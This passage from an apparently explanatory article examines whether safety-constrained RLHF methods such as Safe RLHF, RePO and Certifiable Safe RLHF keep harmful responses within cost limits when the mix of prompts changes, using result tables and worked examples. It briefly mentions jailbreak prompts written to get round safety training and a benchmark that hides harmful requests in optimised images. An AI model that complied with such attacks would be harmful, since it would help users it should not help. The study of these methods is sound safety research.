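| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
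| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In Safe RLHF's result on Llama3.2-3B, low-cost responses clearly compensated for unsafe ones, since the average cost was far below zero even though 23% of the responses were unsafe. RePO had the largest share of safe responses for both language models and did not reduce the reward. But 4% and 9% of its responses were still unsafe according to the cost model, so it did not keep every response within the limit.

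The Llama3.2-3B comparison is fairer because Peng and colleagues trained all three versions themselves, though with different learning rates. For Alpaca-7B, they used baseline models that other groups had trained and published.

GPT-4's figures are averages over 518 prompts from five collections. With RePO, 94% of Alpaca-7B's responses were safe on prompts from the original dataset, but only 49% were safe on a set about physical safety, such as requests for advice that could injure someone. The physical-safety set made up about 19% of the prompts. If it made up more than 27% and the other collections kept their relative proportions, the overall share of safe responses would fall from 72% to below 70%. The ranking of methods can also change with the mix of prompts, because SACPO did better than RePO on a small set of controversial topics.

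These results do not show whether the average cost stayed within its limit on the other collections. Peng and colleagues thought their cost model might be inaccurate on such different prompts, so they did not apply it there.

### Guarantees for one distribution of prompts

Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore set some prompts aside for a final test. They train on the remaining prompts with a stricter limit, which makes the model more likely to pass. With a limit of zero, the model passes if

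$$\bar C+t\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}\le 0,$$

where $\bar C$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs on $m$ test prompts, and $t$ depends on the required confidence. If the model fails, the method returns no model. Under the test's statistical assumptions, the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most a chosen $\delta$.

The guarantee covers the average cost under one distribution of prompts. If the model with costs of −10 and 5 is tested on 50 copies of each prompt with $\delta=0.1$, the left-hand side is about −1.5 and the model passes easily. If the second prompt's share later rises to 70%, the average cost becomes 0.5 and the model exceeds the limit. A larger test on the old mix would only estimate the average cost under that mix more precisely. Chittepu and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes the prompt distribution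 stays the same, and they warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common.

In 30 trials with $\delta=0.1$, the method never returned an unsafe model. If its true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be only 4%, so the result supports the guarantee for the tested distribution.

Testing each group of prompts separately would extend the guarantee to other mixes. With two groups, each test could use $\delta=0.05$. If the model passed both, its average cost would be within the limit for every mix of the two groups, with an overall error probability of at most 10%. The prompts within each group would still have to follow the same distribution as in the test.

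Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. Writing $J_R$ and $J_C$ for the average reward and cost over prompts and responses, they maximise

$$J_R-\lambda\max\{J_C-d,\,0\}.$$

The formula resembles RePO's but takes the positive part after averaging, so safety compensation remains possible. With a limit of zero, costs of −10 and 5 incur no penalty because their average is below zero. Pandit and colleagues state that their limit holds in expectation, not for each response, because they expect a worst-case limit to make the optimisation brittle.

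This penalty does solve one problem that arises with a fixed multiplier. In the two-state example, any fixed $\lambda$ above 2 makes the correct $q$ the unique best choice for each $\beta$ between 0.3 and 0.6, which no ordinary penalty can do. The correct $q$ still depends on $\beta$.

Pandit and colleagues state in a theorem that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the absolute value of the reward. This threshold is too low by a factor of two if rewards can be negative, because exceeding the limit could then raise the reward from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, and $\lambda$ would have to be at least $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. With either threshold, the theorem requires an exact optimum and applies to the average over one prompt distribution. In their experiments, they choose a moderate $\lambda$ by trial without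 calculating $R_{\max}$.

They also tested 120 new jailbreak prompts, which users write to get round safety training. Their own cost model classified 14 of their model's responses as unsafe, compared with 98 for Safe RLHF. Those 14 are still 12% of the total, so a larger share of jailbreak prompts could push the average over a strict limit.

Whether a model satisfies a limit on the whole distribution of costs can also depend on the mix of prompts. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) require that the trained model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost. Suppose two prompts are equally common. The reference model's responses cost −10 on the first prompt and 5 on the second, while the trained model's cost 5 on the first and −10 on the second. If the comparison pools both prompts, the two cost distributions are identical and the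 requirement holds. It fails if the first prompt becomes more common than the second.

Other methods leave the language model unchanged and apply the penalty when it generates a response. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) estimates the penalty's multiplier from a small calibration set, so the multiplier may be wrong for a different mix of prompts.

### Tests on other prompts

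As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a language model under a cost limit, changed only the proportions of the prompts, and measured whether the limit still holds. Recent work has instead focused on constraints that depend less on these proportions.

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own constraint and multiplier. The probability of a given refusal must be above a threshold for a harmful prompt and below a threshold for a harmless one. A rare prompt therefore has its own constraint instead of a small weight in an average. Hounie and colleagues report smaller violations among the worst cases. But a new prompt has no multiplier, so the model's behaviour on it depends on how well the model generalises.

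The closest test of a limit on different prompts is in *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026). Han trained a model that answers questions about images and set two limits of 10%, one on harmful assistance with harmful prompts and one on refusals of harmless prompts. Changing the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts cannot break either limit, but a change within one of the groups can.

An independent judge rated 4.8% of the responses to 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts as harmful. On HADES, a benchmark that Han had not used in training, the rate was 12.8%, above the 10% limit. Standard training without limits gave higher rates on both, at 8.9% and 28.9%. HADES hides harmful requests in specially optimised images, so the higher rate there may come from new kinds of attack as well as from a different mix of familiar ones.

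Errors in the cost score complicate such tests. Han's automatic scorer initially overstated the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 16 percentage points. The model refused only about 2% of them, but the scorer put the rate well above the 10% limit, so the multiplier kept rising as if the limit were impossible to meet. Han corrected the scores with labelled responses to training prompts. The scorer's error could differ on other prompts, so a test after a change in the prompt mix would need new labels as well as new costs.
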